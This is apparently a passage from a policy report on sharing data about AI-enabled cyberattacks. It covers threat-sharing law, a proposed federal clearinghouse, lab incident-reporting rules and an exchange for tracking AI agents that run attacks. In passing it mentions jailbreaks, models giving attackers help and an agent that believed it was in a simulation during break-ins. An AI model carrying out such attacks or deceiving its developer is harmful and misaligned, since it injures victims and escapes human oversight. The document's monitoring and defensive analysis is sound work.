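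Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. A lab can share an attacker's internet address under a temporary law, but it has less reason to spend years building a system that depends on that law.

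Even a permanent renewal might not cover everything a tripwire needs. A finding that a model now gives beginners substantial help with malware is less clearly a sign of a threat than an internet address used in an attack. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that Gold Eagle needs legal protections comparable to those in the 2015 act and clear authority to share AI-related flaws.

Others think companies exaggerate the legal obstacles. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, calls them "a myth" and points out that American competition authorities have long accepted the exchange of technical security data. That is a good argument for sharing internet addresses and malware, but it is less convincing for a joint response. If several labs agreed to withdraw a model's hacking abilities whenever a shared alarm went off, they would be agreeing to restrict what they sell, which competition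 authorities might treat very differently. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under competition and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give the government.

### The case against a central clearinghouse

Critics of Gold Eagle can point to an earlier federal system, Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets organisations automatically exchange technical signs of cyberattacks. The Internet Governance Project reports that participation fell by 65% from its 2020 peak to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024, which implies a peak of roughly 300. The volume of shared data rose in 2024, but one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection.

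This would be a serious problem for a tripwire, because the number of new indicators could fall by almost nine-tenths if that platform stopped contributing, or rise if it adopted a better scanner, even if attacks hadn't changed. Users of the federal data also complained that it lacked the context they needed to act on it safely.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports more practical objections. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that the clearinghouse could coordinate only the people who chose to take part. Carnegie Mellon's centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A single database of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for criminals and hostile governments.

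Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued that private companies were already doing the work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard had launched their own projects to coordinate fixes. Critics also questioned why the Treasury was in charge, since CISA and Carnegie Mellon had much longer relationships with the researchers who find flaws.

Moussouris still saw "real value" in a clearinghouse that confirmed reports, removed duplicates and told everyone affected about the fix. She also wanted the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether Gold Eagle had helped.

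The Internet Governance Project prefers to give defenders direct access to powerful models, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. This is a strong alternative to centralisation for fixing software, because each company knows its own systems best, but it does much less for early warning. A bank that fixes a flaw does not learn whether criminals are using AI to attack other banks. The case against centralisation is therefore weaker for counting misuse than for distributing fixes, although a central store of misuse records would be just as attractive to hackers.

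### What the law requires labs to report

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. The rules differ mainly in how serious the harm must be and how quickly the developer must act.

| Rule | Main incidents covered | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after the theft or loss of control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
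| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious breaches of cybersecurity or fundamental rights, and serious disruption of essential services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

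SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model must also have acted in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Most of the AI-assisted crimes that labs have described fall well short of this threshold. SB 53 would probably not require a report of GTG-1002 or of the extortionist linked to ShinyHunters, since nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage from either. Google found a zero-day exploit in May 2026 and may have stopped the criminals before they used it. The case was such a useful warning because it came before any harm, but the lack of harm also means that SB 53 would not cover it.

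New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline helps only if an event qualifies for a report.

The European rules come closer to requiring reports of ordinary malicious use, because a single death can be enough to require one. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a first report is due within two days if a model's involvement seriously disrupts essential services, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A criminal who used a model to shut down a hospital could therefore trigger a report to the AI Office, but an attempt that defenders stopped might not.

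Below these levels, a lab that discovers a customer committing a crime can usually decide for itself whether to tell anyone. Child sexual abuse is the clearest exception, because American law requires online services to report apparent cases to NCMEC. Victims may have their own reporting duties. A 2022 American law will require operators of essential services to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the agency had not finished the necessary regulation by February 2026.

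Lawmakers could require labs to report less serious cases, but the Forum warns that broad definitions would bury important reports among trivial ones. NCMEC's experience supports this concern, since more than a million mistaken reports from Amazon distorted its AI figures for 2025. The Forum also argues that short deadlines lead companies to report before they understand what happened.

A narrower rule could avoid both problems by requiring labs to report, within a few days, any confirmed case in which their model contributed substantially to a zero-day exploit or an attack on essential services. Labs would first send a brief notice with the date, the model and the suspected ability, and could follow it with a fuller account. The EU's Code already separates first reports from later ones. For common crimes such as fraud, quarterly totals would be more useful than thousands of separate notices.

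### A proposed exchange for AI-run attacks

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to collect evidence about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. AI labs, cloud companies and other services that agents depend on would report suspicious activity to it. Its analysts would look for patterns that no single company could see, warn possible victims and help members stop the attacks.

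The model for exchanging this data is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share evidence of online fraud. It grew from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shared were new to the organisations that received them. This is good evidence that rivals can exchange security data on a large scale. The comparison is limited because a fraudulent web address means much the same to every company, whereas a request for help with a network scanner could come from a criminal or an authorised tester. The recipient may need the rest of the conversation to tell which.

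The proposal would also include more companies than the Forum. Small AI developers matter because attackers can combine several models, and cloud companies may notice someone running an open-weight model on rented computers. But members share less when they do not trust each other. The financial industry dealt with this by forming a small group of the largest institutions within a much wider network, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

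One model for sharing data quickly is an American programme in which electricity companies install devices that automatically send data about their network activity to a central team. It covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. An AI equivalent could monitor the points where customers' requests enter a lab's systems, or connect decoy servers run by different members. Monitoring requests would be far more intrusive because they can contain private conversations. A pilot with a few members would show the minimum data the exchange needs to detect attacks.

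Nobody has settled who would fund or run a shared monitoring body. Government funding could help keep its warnings open to everyone. Membership fees would provide steadier income but might exclude small organisations. One central body would produce more consistent analysis than several regional ones, but a single break-in could expose everyone's data.

The exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would also have competition from an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the alliance's August 2026 plan to confidentially share information about AI agents' failures. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the plan's designers modelled it on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. The designers would expect a report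 even if an agent had believed it was in a simulation, as Claude did in several of its break-ins. This plan is better suited to monitoring autonomy thresholds, while the exchange is better suited to tracking criminals.

### What the exchange would need to support a tripwire

The exchange would first need comparable reports. Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise labs' current alerts for leaving out the exact model version, the jailbreak used and the software around the model. They propose a common standard for alerts that would require these details and give priority to attackers' methods over internet addresses, which an AI agent can change easily. The model version matters most for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because it lets the developer compare the attack with its own test results.

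Pooling cases could reveal a threshold had been crossed when no single company's data would show it. For example, a tripwire might be set at two confirmed AI-built zero-days in three months. If Anthropic and OpenAI each found one, neither would reach the threshold alone, but their combined cases would. The exchange would also have to check whether both companies had seen parts of the same attack, or one criminal could set off the alarm. Matches in payment details, target lists or code could help identify these duplicates.

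The exchange would need each member's total number of users, a record of changes to each member's detection systems, and regular checks of random samples. Without these, the exchange's figures would be as hard to interpret as those from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts.

The exchange would also have to share findings faster than labs publish them, because open-weight models can catch up in about two months. Members could receive a confidential warning within days, and a public report could follow later. The exchange would also need evidence from decoys and victims to cover attackers who run their own models.

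Finally, someone would have to act on the warnings. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want the exchange to coordinate action against attackers, but they leave the legal and technical requirements for later research and do not connect the exchange to labs' capability thresholds. Members could commit in advance to retest any model named in a confirmed case and to give the results to a government testing body such as AISI. An analyst who does not work for the model's developer should decide whether a case is confirmed, since the developer could lose customers if it is.
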